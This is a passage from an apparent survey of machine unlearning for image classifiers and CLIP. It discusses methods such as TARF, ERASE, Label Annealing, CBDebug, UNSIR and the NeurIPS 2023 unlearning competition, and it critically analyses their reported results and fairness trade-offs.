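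In model mismatch, the forget set is already complete, so there is nothing to find in the first phase and most of the forgetting happens in the second. For most CIFAR-10 tasks, Zhu and colleagues use ten epochs, $k = 0.02$ and $t_0 = 2$. The ascent weight then starts at 0.016 and reaches zero after eight epochs. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first ascent steps are about as strong as in their plain gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.0001. (The paper describes the last phase as starting at $t_0$, but under the formula it starts $t_0$ epochs before the end.) A run on CIFAR-10 takes about a tenth as long as retraining.

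The ablations mostly support this design:

- On two model-mismatch tasks, shrinking the ascent weight brought forget accuracy closer to the retrained reference than keeping it constant or increasing it.
- When forgetting "boy" and "girl" in the ordinary case, an initial weight of about 0.05 worked well, and larger values reduced retain accuracy.
- Once the first phase has found the missing classes, leaving them out of training forgets them about as well as applying gradient ascent to them, and does less damage to the other classes.
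- In model mismatch on CIFAR-100, TARF's gap was 4.87 for a VGG-19 network, 2.89 for a ResNet-18 and 2.11 for a WideResNet. The corresponding gaps for fine-tuning were 6.89, 8.11 and 8.29.

Zhu and colleagues also blocked the gradient at different layers and found that separation mainly changes the deeper layers. They tried six more combinations using a third level of labels, which marks subsets within a class. TARF's gaps ranged from 0.43 to 2.31, compared with 5.59 to 37.23 for gradient ascent.

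In target mismatch, where TARF has a large advantage, it receives the number of missing classes, while the other methods treat those classes as data to preserve. An operator who knows that the concept is "vehicle" could read the list of classes and add the trucks to the forget set, after which any ordinary method would apply. This is even easier in data mismatch, because the network's own label already identifies every image of the concept. A fair comparison would give the other methods the completed forget set. The all-matched task is close to that comparison, and there TARF leads random labels and fine-tuning by a point or less, so better forgetting accounts for little of its advantage in target mismatch.

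Model mismatch is a better test of TARF because every method has the complete forget set. TARF's 89.91% for automobiles is close to the reference's 87.76%, although the original network's score was presumably not much higher than either figure.

### Forgetting a dog breed but keeping "dog"

A large general-purpose model may have no fixed set of labels. CLIP compares an image with whatever text labels the user supplies, so it can answer "pointer" or "dog" for the same photograph. Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, argue that unlearning requests for such models should name the knowledge to remove, because regulators and business customers have no access to the training data. Retraining such a model to serve as a reference is also impractical. In their main experiment, the goal is for CLIP to stop recognising certain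 dog breeds but still recognise each breed's parent class, such as "retriever" or "setter".

They took 99 breeds from ImageNet, with 200 training images for each, and used no separate retain set. Instead, they used the forget images themselves to preserve other knowledge. One penalty keeps CLIP's probabilities for the parent classes close to the original ones, and another does the same for the breeds that should survive. To remove a breed $y$ from an image $x$, they minimise

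$$\max\Big[0,\; m + \text{sim}(x,y) - \max_{y'\neq y}\text{sim}(x,y')\Big]$$

where sim is CLIP's similarity between the image and a label. The loss reaches zero once some other breed leads by the margin $m$, so it has the stopping point that gradient ascent lacks. The table shows accuracy on test images.

| Method | Forgotten breeds | Their parent classes | Other breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 93.40 | 86.20 | 65.55 |
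| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.57 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 3.00 | 77.40 | 35.96 |
| Random relabelling | 43.80 | 44.80 | 45.64 |
| NPO with KL penalties | 8.00 | 88.00 | 53.91 |
| Margin loss with KL penalties | 2.00 | 88.20 | 54.56 |

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is another loss designed to prevent excessive forgetting. The margin loss removes the breeds and keeps their parent classes, but accuracy on the other breeds falls by eleven points. The paper's utility score of 92.68 partly hides this drop because it averages accuracy on those breeds with two parent-class scores that changed much less. Removing a whole parent class and all its breeds while preserving the rest was harder.

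Tan and Gong also tested the models edited with the ImageNet photographs on a different collection, Oxford Pets, and the findings cast more doubt on the earlier result. The margin method removed only 27% of CLIP's original accuracy on the forgotten breeds, and NPO 35%. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty removed 85% but did more damage to everything else. The margin method probably removed so little because its loss stops as soon as the training photographs cross the boundary, while other photographs of the same breed remain on the original side. The forget set contained the right breeds but did not represent them well enough. Using 30 images per breed instead of 10 raised the share of accuracy removed on ImageNet from 70% to 93%, but this does not show that the forgetting carries over to another collection.

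### Suppressing a subclass without changing the network

*On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (Chakrabarti and Baranwal, 2026) also addresses model mismatch, where a network outputs only broad labels, such as "insects", but the operator wants it to forget a subclass, such as cockroaches. ERASE changes the input and leaves all the weights unchanged.

Beforehand, the operator computes the direction in which each subclass's images should change to raise the loss. For subclass $C_i$ with training images $D_i$, this is the average sign of the gradient with respect to the input:

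$$P_i = \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_i}\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Scaling the cockroach direction to length 1 gives $\delta_f$. Averaging the directions of the other insects and scaling the result gives $\delta_r$. The change to an image is then

$$x' = x + \|x\|\,(\epsilon_f\,\delta_f - \epsilon_r\,\delta_r)$$

The first term makes cockroaches harder to classify as insects, and the second preserves the classification of other insects. The operator tunes only the two strengths, $\epsilon_f$ and $\epsilon_r$, on training images of insects.

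When the system is in use, the network first classifies the original image. If the answer is "insects", the system adds the perturbation and runs the network again. Otherwise, it returns the first answer. Images of bees therefore receive the same perturbation as images of cockroaches, and the method depends on the network responding differently to the two.

Chakrabarti and Baranwal give conditions under which this must work, based on how well the gradients of individual images align with the two directions. The conditions use two loss thresholds, $\log K$ and $\log 2$, where $K$ is the number of broad labels. If "insects" is still the top answer, its probability is at least $1/K$ and its loss is at most $\log K$, so a perturbation that raises the loss above $\log K$ guarantees a different answer. A loss below $\log 2$ guarantees that the answer stays "insects", because its probability is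 then above one half. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and many images may satisfy neither.

ERASE only partly suppressed the chosen subclass. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, it reduced average accuracy on that subclass from 82.83% to 28.53%, while accuracy on the other subclasses of the same group fell to 76.01%. Combining gradient ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set did slightly better on both, at 25.76% and 78.61%. ERASE has a clear advantage outside the group because it never alters images that the network assigns to other groups. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy over all the other subclasses was 82.76% with ERASE and 67.45% with the combined method. ERASE worked much less well on brain recordings and on movement data from wearable sensors, where accuracy on the forgotten subclass remained at 71% and 76%.

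Chakrabarti and Baranwal call this "functional forgetting" and acknowledge that it hides the effect of the data without removing it. The method could be useful for a certified medical system that the operator is not allowed to modify. But the network has to recognise a cockroach as an insect before the system can suppress the answer, and anyone with the weights can leave out the perturbation, just as they could leave out the output filter described earlier.

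ERASE also fails to meet the retraining aim in how the model behaves. Chakrabarti and Baranwal want the model to act as if the forgotten data had never existed, but they count low accuracy on the subclass as success. Zhu and colleagues' retrained networks still gave about 88% of the forgotten images the correct broad label, so by that standard ERASE's 28.53% is excessive forgetting. ERASE also fails to meet the independence aim, because the network originally recognised the subclass and its siblings about equally well, and after ERASE its answers depend much more on which subclass an image belongs to.

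ERASE partly fits the looser definition of forgetting, under which the old mapping from inputs to labels must no longer hold, but "suppression" describes it more accurately. The difference matters to people who ask for their data to be removed. In the movement data, the broad labels are activities such as walking, and each subclass is one person performing one activity. If a person withdrew their data, a network retrained without their recordings would probably still recognise their walking from what it had learned about everyone else's. ERASE makes the network recognise their walking less reliably, yet the network keeps everything it learned from them.

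## Removing an attribute's influence on predictions

So far, the concept to forget has been a set of images, such as automobiles, girls or cockroaches. An attribute like gender is different because every face has it. The operator wants the model to keep performing its task without the attribute influencing its predictions, which is the independence aim.

### Why deleting examples is not enough

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Don't Forget Too Much* that deleting every example with such an attribute is impractical. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) also found in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* that deleting data points does not scale to features spread over many examples, so they computed a direct correction to the weights instead. The usual scores, forget accuracy and membership inference, are also poorly suited to this task because they test particular examples,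 and here the examples are supposed to stay.

An operator could still delete some examples to break the link between attribute and label. Suppose the training data for a smile detector contain 100 women, 80 of them labelled "smiling", and 100 men, 40 of them labelled "smiling". A network may learn to treat a woman's face as evidence of a smile. Deleting the 80 smiling women would leave smiling rates of 0% for women and 40% for men, a gap as large as before but in the opposite direction. Deleting 50 of the 60 unsmiling men would bring both rates to 80%, but it would discard a quarter of the data and leave only ten unsmiling men.

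Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025), in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, tried deletion on CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled by attribute. Their network detected smiles, and they measured the demographic parity gap, the difference between the shares of men and women that the network classifies as smiling. Retraining without the forget set made the gap 29.62% larger.

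Deletion did better on the other two tasks. In one, half of the CIFAR-10 bird images had an added red square, which the network could use as a shortcut. Retraining without the altered images reduced the gap by 83.28%. But test accuracy fell from 85.50% to 75.70%, about as much as it would if the network lost one of the ten classes, and the retrained network recognised only 14.10% of the birds with squares. It may have lost much of its ability to recognise birds along with the shortcut. In the other task, certain bird species appeared mostly in distant photographs. Deleting those photographs reduced the gap by 94.51%, but test accuracy fell from 78.69% to 63.03%.

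Gradient ascent combined with training on the retained images reduced the gap on CelebA the most, by 97.37%. However, the network's test accuracy was 50.90%, close to guessing on a two-answer question. A small gap alone is poor evidence of success, as with the recruiting model that rejects everybody. Aylapuram and colleagues nevertheless gave this network their highest combined score for the task, 0.77. The score weights forgetting, privacy and speed each four times as heavily as accuracy or fairness.

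Unwanted attributes can also interfere with ordinary class forgetting. *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget* (2026) gives the example of a network that recognises waterbirds partly by the water behind them. When trained to forget waterbirds, the network mainly stops relying on the water and keeps much of what it learned about the birds. The paper's proposed remedy, CUPID, first splits the forget set by how sharply the loss changes around each example, to treat the water background and the bird's own features separately.

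### Label Annealing

Label Annealing keeps all the examples and changes their labels. *Concept Forgetting Via Label Annealing* sets out a procedure in rounds, each with two stages:

1. The operator runs the current model on all the samples and redistributes the original labels in the light of its predictions. This gives every sample a pseudo-label, a training target that may differ from its true label.
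2. The operator fine-tunes the model on all the samples with their pseudo-labels.

There are no separate forget and retain sets, unlike in the relabelling methods for classes, so the same pseudo-labels have to both weaken the concept's influence and preserve the original task.

The procedure repeats because fine-tuning changes the predictions on which the pseudo-labels depend. Suppose the smile detector starts by classifying 80 women and 40 men as smiling, and after one round it classifies 70 and 50. New pseudo-labels can then be based on the remaining gap of 20 instead of the original 40, or can correct an overshoot if one occurs. Several small corrections may also do less damage than a single large one. However, the model's ordinary mistakes may enter the labels for the next round.

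The paper measures success by concept violation, the extent to which the undesired concept remains in the model's predictions. Label Annealing reduced it by about 85.35% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 73.25% on CIFAR-10 and 69.46% on CelebA. If these reductions are relative to the model before forgetting, as the wording suggests, nearly a third of the original violation remained on CelebA.

A relative reduction does not give the starting level. A fall from 0.40 to 0.06 and a fall from 0.04 to 0.006 are both reductions of 85%, but only the first model started with a large bias. The three percentages therefore do not show which dataset's final model was least biased. They also mean little without accuracy, as the gradient ascent result shows. *Concept Forgetting Via Label Annealing* reports that accuracy stayed high, so a similar collapse is unlikely.

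The 2024 version of *Concept Forgetting Via Label Annealing* gives a more informative comparison because it holds accuracy fixed. At a given accuracy, its method had lower concept violation than the baseline by about 30% on MNIST (26.6–28.5%), CIFAR-10 (28.5–33.3%) and miniImageNet (28.5–35.7%), and by 17.6–76.4% on CelebA.

### What equal rates cost

The smile detector also illustrates the trade-off between independence and accuracy, though this example does not use Label Annealing's own rule. To give each group 60 positive labels, the operator relabels 20 smiling women as "not smiling" and 20 unsmiling men as "smiling". This changes 40 of the 200 labels, so a network that fits the new labels perfectly agrees with only 80% of the old ones.

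No cleverer choice of labels can avoid this cost. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a classifier gives positive answers at the same rate in two groups, the error rates of the groups satisfy

$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \;\geq\; \big|P(Y=1 \mid A=0) - P(Y=1 \mid A=1)\big|$$

where $Y$ is the true label and $A$ is the attribute. The right-hand side is the difference in base rates, meaning the shares of positive labels in the two groups.

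If the network classifies the same share $r$ of each group as smiling, it must be wrong about at least $|0.80 - r|$ of the women and $|r - 0.40|$ of the men. These two numbers always add up to at least 0.40, and the groups are equally large, so the average error is at least 20%.

Any $r$ between 0.40 and 0.80 can reach this minimum, but the choice determines how the errors are divided between the groups. At 0.60, each group has an error rate of 20%. At 0.80, the error rate is 0% for women and 40% for men. With 900 women and 100 men, the overall error rate would then be only 4%. Zhao and Gordon warn that overall error can hide a large error in a minority group in this way.

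The bound makes it harder to judge a method that reports strong forgetting and high accuracy. If the groups in the test data have nearly equal base rates, predictions can be independent of the attribute with almost no loss of accuracy. If the base rates differ widely and the groups are of similar size, the model must either lose accuracy or keep some dependence on the attribute.

These evaluations all count disagreement with the old labels as error. That is reasonable for a smile detector, because the labels record whether somebody smiled. In recruiting, the labels are past decisions that may have been unfair, so a model that disagrees with some of them may be better than one that reproduces them all.

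### Relabelling and reweighting in fairness research

Fairness researchers were changing labels to remove an attribute's influence well before the recent work on concept forgetting. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, wanted a classifier that is as accurate as possible but does not reproduce the discrimination in its training data. One of their techniques is called massaging. Following the description in *Pre-processing Algorithms*, the operator:

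1. trains a model to estimate how likely each example is to be positive;
2. ranks the examples by this score;
3. changes the highest-scoring negatives in the group with the lower base rate to positive, and the lowest-scoring positives in the other group to negative;
4. stops when the base rates are equal, and trains a classifier on the new labels.

In the smile example, each pair of changes narrows the gap by two percentage points, so 20 pairs close it. The ranking restricts the changes to doubtful cases, such as faint smiles.

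Massaging changes only as many labels as necessary, and does so once, before the final classifier is trained. It does not adjust them again if that classifier still favours one group. Label Annealing redistributes the labels of all the samples and rechecks the model's predictions in every round, which should help when the model does not fit the new labels well. It also starts from a trained model, while massaging prepares data for training a new one.

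Relabelling of this kind can train a network to use gender. Suppose the ranking model scores a faintly smiling woman 0.55 and a man with an even fainter smile 0.45. Massaging may label the woman "not smiling" and the man "smiling". To fit both labels, a network has to recognise gender and apply different standards to women and men. Its answers can therefore be statistically independent of gender even though it uses gender to reach them. Changing only the person's apparent gender could change the answer, which many people would not call forgetting.

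Reweighting, another of Kamiran and Calders' techniques, leaves the labels alone. An example with attribute $a$ and label $y$ gets the weight

$$w(a,y) = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)}$$

which is the frequency the combination would have if attribute and label were independent, divided by its actual frequency. In the smile data, this gives 0.75 for smiling women, 2 for unsmiling women, 1.5 for smiling men and 0.67 for unsmiling men. The weighted totals are then 60 smiling and 40 unsmiling in each group.

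The weights remove the benefit of guessing from gender, but they do not force the network to classify women and men as smiling at equal rates. A network that recognises smiles perfectly would still classify 80 women and 40 men as smiling, because every label is still correct. Massaging, by contrast, is meant to equalise these rates.

### Removing a named concept and retraining

Massaging and reweighting require the attribute's value for each training example. When these annotations exist, Xu and colleagues can also change the images. They train one network to mask the images and a second, adversarial network to predict the attribute from the masked images. The masks should prevent this prediction but keep enough information for the original task. The operator then fine-tunes the model on the masked images. For attributes without annotations, they train a layer to separate visual patterns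 and filter out the unwanted ones.

A concept bottleneck model can supply approximate annotations itself. It first scores an image on each of a list of concepts that people can interpret, such as "hooked seabird beak" or "beach", and a simple final layer combines the scores into a label. An expert can read the list and delete the concepts that should not affect the label.

Enouen and Galhotra (2025) found in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* that deleting concepts often fails on its own. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, or the model may have relied so heavily on the deleted ones that it no longer works. Ordinary retraining on the same data can bring the shortcut back. In a model that separates waterbirds from landbirds, the original waterbird concepts included "beach", "harbor" and "lake". After these were removed and the model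 was retrained in the ordinary way, "water" took their place, and "bamboo" appeared among the landbird concepts.

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, changes the data before retraining. After an expert has marked the undesired concepts, it works in three steps:

1. It uses the original model to score every training image for the undesired concepts. These scores replace manual annotations.
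2. It makes a copy of the data in which the task labels are shuffled, and trains a classifier to tell shuffled pairs of scores and labels from real ones. If $\eta$ is the estimated probability that a pair is shuffled, the image gets the weight $\eta/(1-\eta)$.
3. It picks mostly images with low weights and mixes in pictures of undesired concepts, for example by adding bamboo to a photograph of a waterbird on water. The image keeps its label, "waterbird".

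Shuffling makes scores and labels independent, so the weight in the second step estimates the same ratio as Kamiran and Calders' formula. Unlike simple counting, a classifier can handle many concepts with continuous scores. The operator then fine-tunes the model on the altered images with these weights.

The table gives results for a bottleneck model built on CLIP, with only the final layer retrained. A language model chose the concepts to remove, in place of a human expert. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of label and attribute where the model is least accurate, such as waterbirds on land.

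| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.5 | 25.8 | 76.2 | 8.7 |
| Removal only | 64.6 | 2.5 | 19.9 | 6.5 |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 69.0 | 38.0 | 79.9 | 22.2 |
| Removal and reweighted retraining | 80.1 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 53.3 |
| CBDebug | 76.0 | 58.3 | 68.7 | 51.3 |

On CelebA, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy by 42.6 points and lowered average accuracy by 7.5. On Waterbirds it improved both measures, so reducing a model's reliance on a shortcut does not always lower average accuracy. Reweighting without the altered images did slightly better on both datasets, which suggests that most of the improvement there comes from the weights. The images seem to help more on two other datasets. On MetaShift, for example, worst-group accuracy was 87.5% with them and 84.1% without.

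The size of these gains is uncertain because, over three runs, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 15.8 points for reweighting alone and 6.0 for CBDebug. Six human users also marked concepts in PIP-Net, a different kind of bottleneck model that started with much higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy rose by less, from 71.9% to 79.4%.

Enouen and Galhotra conclude that CBDebug removes the dependence on the undesired concepts, and the new lists of concepts support this. But both columns of the table still show a gap of about 17 points between average and worst-group accuracy, so some dependence probably remains. These results also don't measure independence in the strict sense, since a model can become more accurate on its worst group and still give positive answers at different rates for different groups.

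### When independence is the wrong goal

If more women than men in the smile data really are smiling, a detector that finds equal numbers of smiles in both groups is less accurate. After relabelling to 60 smiles in each group, a network that fits the new labels recognises 75% of the women's smiles and all of the men's. It also labels a third of the unsmiling men as smiling, but none of the unsmiling women. A perfect detector would have a demographic parity gap of 40 points but would recognise smiles equally well in women and men.

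Equalised odds is a more suitable goal here. It requires that people with the same true label have the same chance of a positive answer in both groups. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) also discusses accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates. Both goals permit a perfect classifier even when base rates differ, but they can conflict with independence in practice. When Aylapuram and colleagues applied SCRUB to the CelebA smile detector, the demographic parity gap fell by 57.6%, but the equalised odds gap grew by 71.05%.

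Both alternatives assume that the labels are correct. A recruiting model that perfectly imitated past decisions would satisfy both, however unfair those decisions were. The choice therefore depends largely on whether the operator trusts the labels. Independence makes more sense when differences between the groups come from the bias that the operator wants to remove than when they are real features of the task.

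A concept can also be irrelevant to one class and essential to another. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) describes a classifier that uses the stripes on hurdles to recognise horses. Suppressing stripes everywhere would correct this mistake, but the classifier needs stripes to tell zebras from horses. The paper proposes suppressing a concept only under certain conditions, so that stripes are not suppressed in zebra images. CBDebug cannot make this distinction directly, because its experts mark a concept as undesirable for the whole task.

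Even where independence is the right goal, a model's predictions may be independent of an attribute only on the data used to test the model. *Deep Concept Removal* (2023) raises this problem for methods that train a model's features to be independent of an attribute. For example, a recruiting model that shortlists everyone with at least five years' experience is independent of gender if equal shares of the men and women in the data have that experience. In a region where a smaller share of women than men have it, the same model would shortlist a larger share of the men.

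## Forgetting as one stage of a longer procedure

A forgetting step usually damages other classes as well as the target concept, because similar classes share features. Many methods therefore add a repair stage, usually ordinary training on the retain set. SCRUB ends with extra passes through the retained images, TARF has a restoring phase, and the head-bias study's two-stage method first disturbs the head and then retrains it. Methods for forgetting attributes also work in stages. Label Annealing alternates relabelling with fine-tuning, and CBDebug removes concepts before retraining.

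Repair can also restore features that the forgotten concept relied on. Training on dogs strengthens the features that dogs share with cats, such as fur, and a cat photograph will activate them too. The network still tends not to answer "cat" because, as in plain fine-tuning on the retain set, every dog photograph also lowers the cat score. The old answer is more likely to return when the repair uses the original weights or the original network's outputs, because both still contain the concept.

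### Erasing and repairing in the NeurIPS competition

The first competition on unlearning at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, ran from September to November 2023 and drew 1,121 teams. *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, by the organisers Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), describes the task and analyses seven of the eight best entries. Teams submitted code to edit a ResNet-18 that sorted photographs of faces into ten age groups. The code had to remove the influence of certain people, whose photographs made up about 2% of the training data. The target for forget accuracy, the accuracy on these photographs, was far from zero because the task was to delete records rather than a class. Networks retrained without the photographs still put 85.6% of them in the right age group.

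Teams saw neither the photographs nor the network. The organisers ran each submission 512 times with a total limit of eight hours, or about 56 seconds per run. They put the limit at roughly a fifth of the time retraining takes.

The score measures how well an attacker could tell edited networks from retrained ones. For each deleted photograph, the organisers collected the confidence in the correct label from hundreds of networks of both kinds. They then looked for the threshold, or pair of thresholds, that best separated the two groups. The false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) of a threshold rule give an estimate

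$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\; \log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant, and the largest estimate counts. If the best rule errs on 40% of the networks of each kind, $\hat\varepsilon$ is about $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. If it errs on only 5%, $\hat\varepsilon$ is about 2.94.

Photographs earn points in steps of 0.5. A value below 0.5 earns one point, and each further step halves the points, so the two examples earn 1 and 1/32. (The printed formula would start at two points, which doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged.) The average over all deleted photographs is the forgetting quality $\mathcal F$. With $R$ and $T$ for retain and test accuracy and stars for the retrained reference, the final score is

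$$\mathcal F \times \frac{R}{R^*} \times \frac{T}{T^*}$$

A network whose two accuracies are both 5% below the reference keeps about 90% of its points.

Most of the leading entries had an erasing stage followed by a repair stage. The table lists them by rank and omits the fifth-placed entry because the organisers could not reproduce it.

| Entry | Erasing | Repairing |
|---|---|---|
| Fanchuan | Push predictions on deleted photographs towards equal probabilities, then separate them from retained ones with a contrastive loss | One pass through the retain set after each of eight contrastive passes |
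| Kookmin | Reset the 30% of convolutional weights with the smallest gradients in the NegGrad+ loss | Train on the retain set, with a tenth of the normal gradient for the convolutional weights that were not reset |
| Seif | Add random noise to the convolutional weights | Train on the retain set, with most weight on the commonest age group |
| Sebastian | Reset the 99% of weights closest to zero | Train on the retain set and match how uncertain the original network was |
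| Amnesiacs | Reset the first layer and the head | Imitate the original network on held-out photographs, then train on the retain set |
| Sun | Reset the head and add noise to random layers | Retrain the noisy layers, then the whole network |
| Forget | Reset random layers, several times | Imitate the original network on noisy retained photographs |

(The Amnesiacs team has no connection with Graves and colleagues' method of nearly the same name.)

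In five of the seven entries, all but Fanchuan and Kookmin, the erasing stage does not use the deleted photographs, so it would be the same whoever had asked for deletion. These methods damage the whole network and then repair it by training on the retained photographs, which determine what the network relearns. Much of the selection therefore happens during repair. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that the labels "erasing" and "repair" are approximate, since training on the retain set also causes passive forgetting.

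Several entries beat the established methods they were compared with, including SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SalUn. Sebastian had the best forgetting quality but lost the most points for accuracy, as expected for a method that resets 99% of the weights. SCRUB had high accuracy but weak forgetting. The comparison somewhat favours the entries, because the teams had spent weeks improving this score. To reduce this advantage, the organisers tuned the older methods on the same score, trying up to 27 settings for each, and added a repair stage to random relabelling.

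The advantage did not always carry over to new data. When the task was to forget certain writers in a collection of handwritten characters, Sebastian was by far the best entry with its old settings. The organisers tried 27 settings for Fanchuan, the winner of the competition, and found none that worked well. Random relabelling with repair overtook some of the competition entries after light tuning.

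To see whether the stages work independently, the organisers put Seif's repair stage into two other entries, adjusting the learning rate to keep its average unchanged. It helped Kookmin slightly and made Fanchuan worse. Fanchuan switches between erasing and repairing after every pass, and the organisers suspect this makes it more sensitive to Seif's uneven step sizes. Replacing Seif's own repair stage with plain training on the retain set made little difference. A repair stage that works well after one erasing method therefore does not necessarily work well after another, although retuning after the swap might have changed the result.

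### Impairing with noise

An operator who has already deleted the images of a class can still damage the network's knowledge of it. *Fast yet Effective Machine Unlearning* (Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method for this called UNSIR (unlearning by selective impair and repair). The operator starts with random noise and adjusts it until the original network's loss is high when the noise is labelled as the forgotten class, such as "cat". In the impairment stage, the operator trains the network on this noise, with that label, together with some retained images. In the repair stage, the operator trains it on retained images only.

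UNSIR trains the network on noise images labelled "cat", whereas relabelling uses real cat images with wrong labels. During impairment, every natural training image pushes the cat score down, and only the noise images push it up. The network can fit these data by associating "cat" with patterns that no real cat has.

Song, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Forgetting without Access*, extend this idea to an operator who has no images of the forgotten class and only 5% to 20% of the others. They train a generator to produce the synthetic images by minimising

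$$L = \frac{\lambda}{L_{\max}} + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\min}$$

$L_{\max}$ is the original network's loss on the synthetic images when they are labelled as the forgotten class. $L_{\min}$ is the loss on retained images after a trial round of training on the synthetic and retained images together. The generator is thus trained to produce images that contradict what the network has learned about the class but do little harm to the other classes. Using $1/L_{\max}$ instead of $-L_{\max}$ keeps the first term from decreasing without limit, much as the capped loss does in label-agnostic forgetting. The weight $\lambda$ shifts during training towards whichever term is larger.

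The operator then fine-tunes the classifier in two phases. The erasure phase uses synthetic and retained images with a high learning rate, and the recovery phase uses only the retained images with a low one. Song and colleagues varied the images in the erasure phase and the two learning rates. The table shows their results for one CIFAR-10 class with 10% of the retained data. In their main experiment, the original network correctly classified 85.82% of the images in that class and 90.23% of the images in the other classes.

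| Images in the erasure phase | Learning rate | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic and retained | High, then low | 0.00 | 87.54 |
| Synthetic and retained | High in both phases | 0.00 | 58.66 |
| Synthetic and retained | Low in both phases | 33.15 | 88.19 |
| Synthetic only | High, then low | 0.00 | 60.81 |
| Retained only | High, then low | 11.30 | 77.16 |
| Retained only | Low in both phases | 38.70 | 88.82 |

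The high rate is 0.004 and the low rate is 0.0004, although the paper lists 0.004 for both in the two-rate version, presumably a misprint. With the low rate throughout, the network still recognised a third of the class. The high rate removed the class completely, but keeping it for the recovery phase lowered retain accuracy by 29 points. Both rates are necessary here, at least with so little data.

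Leaving the retained images out of the erasure phase lowered the final retain accuracy from 87.54% to 60.81%, even though the recovery phase was the same. Limiting the damage during erasure seems to matter about as much as repairing it later, though an operator with the full retain set might recover more.

The last two rows show that training on the retained images also causes some of the forgetting, since low-rate training on them alone cut accuracy on the class by more than half. No row gives accuracy after the erasure phase alone, so the results do not show how much accuracy the recovery phase regained.

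The new method's gain over UNSIR is modest for the time it takes. Both methods removed the CIFAR-10 class completely. With 10% of the retained data, retain accuracy was 87.93% for the new method and 84.19% for UNSIR. The new method took 598 seconds to train the generator and 22 seconds to fine-tune, while UNSIR took 27 seconds in total. Song and colleagues justify the extra time mainly with plots of the networks' features, in which examples of the forgotten class stay clustered after UNSIR but scatter after the new method.

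Their comparison with other methods is less informative. Gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn normally need the forget set, so Song and colleagues gave them random noise in its place. The retrained network was also trained on only the small retained sample, and with 10% of the CIFAR-10 data it reached only 58.43% accuracy. Beating it is therefore weak evidence that a method comes close to a network retrained on all the data outside the forget set.

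### Repairing CLIP without its training data

CLIP poses a harder repair problem because nobody editing it is likely to have its training data. A small retain set covers only a fraction of what the model can recognise. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*, use three stages:

1. **Forgetting.** The operator selects layers that matter much more for the forget set than for similar retained images, and trains them to lower the similarity between the forgotten images and their text label.
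2. **Reminding.** The operator fine-tunes the model on the retained images. Small changes to these images first bring their feature statistics closer to those stored in CLIP from its original training.
3. **Restoring.** The operator averages the edited weights with the original ones.

In one experiment, the model had to forget the airplanes in CIFAR-10 but still recognise airplanes in ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of reminding steps and kept the other settings fixed:

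| Reminding steps | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other CIFAR-10 classes | 59.8 | 63.2 | 65.6 | 41.4 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 44.9 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 25.8 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

The scores at 10 steps match those for a larger version of CLIP, which originally scored 64.4% on the other CIFAR-10 classes and 62.3% on ImageNet. Up to 20 steps, repair raised the score on the classes in the retain set but lowered it on ImageNet. After that, both scores fell. Someone who checked only CIFAR-10 would choose 20 steps and miss the drop on ImageNet.

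The late drop in performance on the retained classes is surprising because the model was training on them. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to drift away from the original weights. A more specific cause may be the averaging in the last stage, since averaging two distant sets of weights can produce a poor model even if each set works well alone. Their baseline supports this explanation. Plain fine-tuning on the retained classes, without averaging, reached 94.6% on them, although it almost wiped out performance on ImageNet.

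The restoring stage has a more direct trade-off. The next table shows what happened as the original weights' share of the average rose.

| Share of the original weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 airplanes (to forget) | 0.0 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 68.8 |
| Other CIFAR-10 classes | 22.7 | 42.7 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 78.7 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 22.4 | 41.2 | 43.5 | 60.5 |

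(The paper's formula gives this share to the edited weights, but only the reverse reading fits the results.)

At a share of 0.9, ImageNet accuracy is nearly back to normal, but recognition of the airplanes is also nearly back to its original 69.2%. The main results use 0.65. Zhang and colleagues' formula selects the share that gives the highest accuracy on a small calibration set of other images. Taken literally, this rule would favour the original weights and restore recognition of the airplanes, so a workable rule also needs a limit on forget accuracy.

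### Learning from a teacher that knew the concept

A repair stage can also use the original network as a teacher, as SCRUB does. The teacher's outputs carry more information than labels because they show how much each image resembles the other classes, but they can also reflect what the teacher learned from the deleted data.

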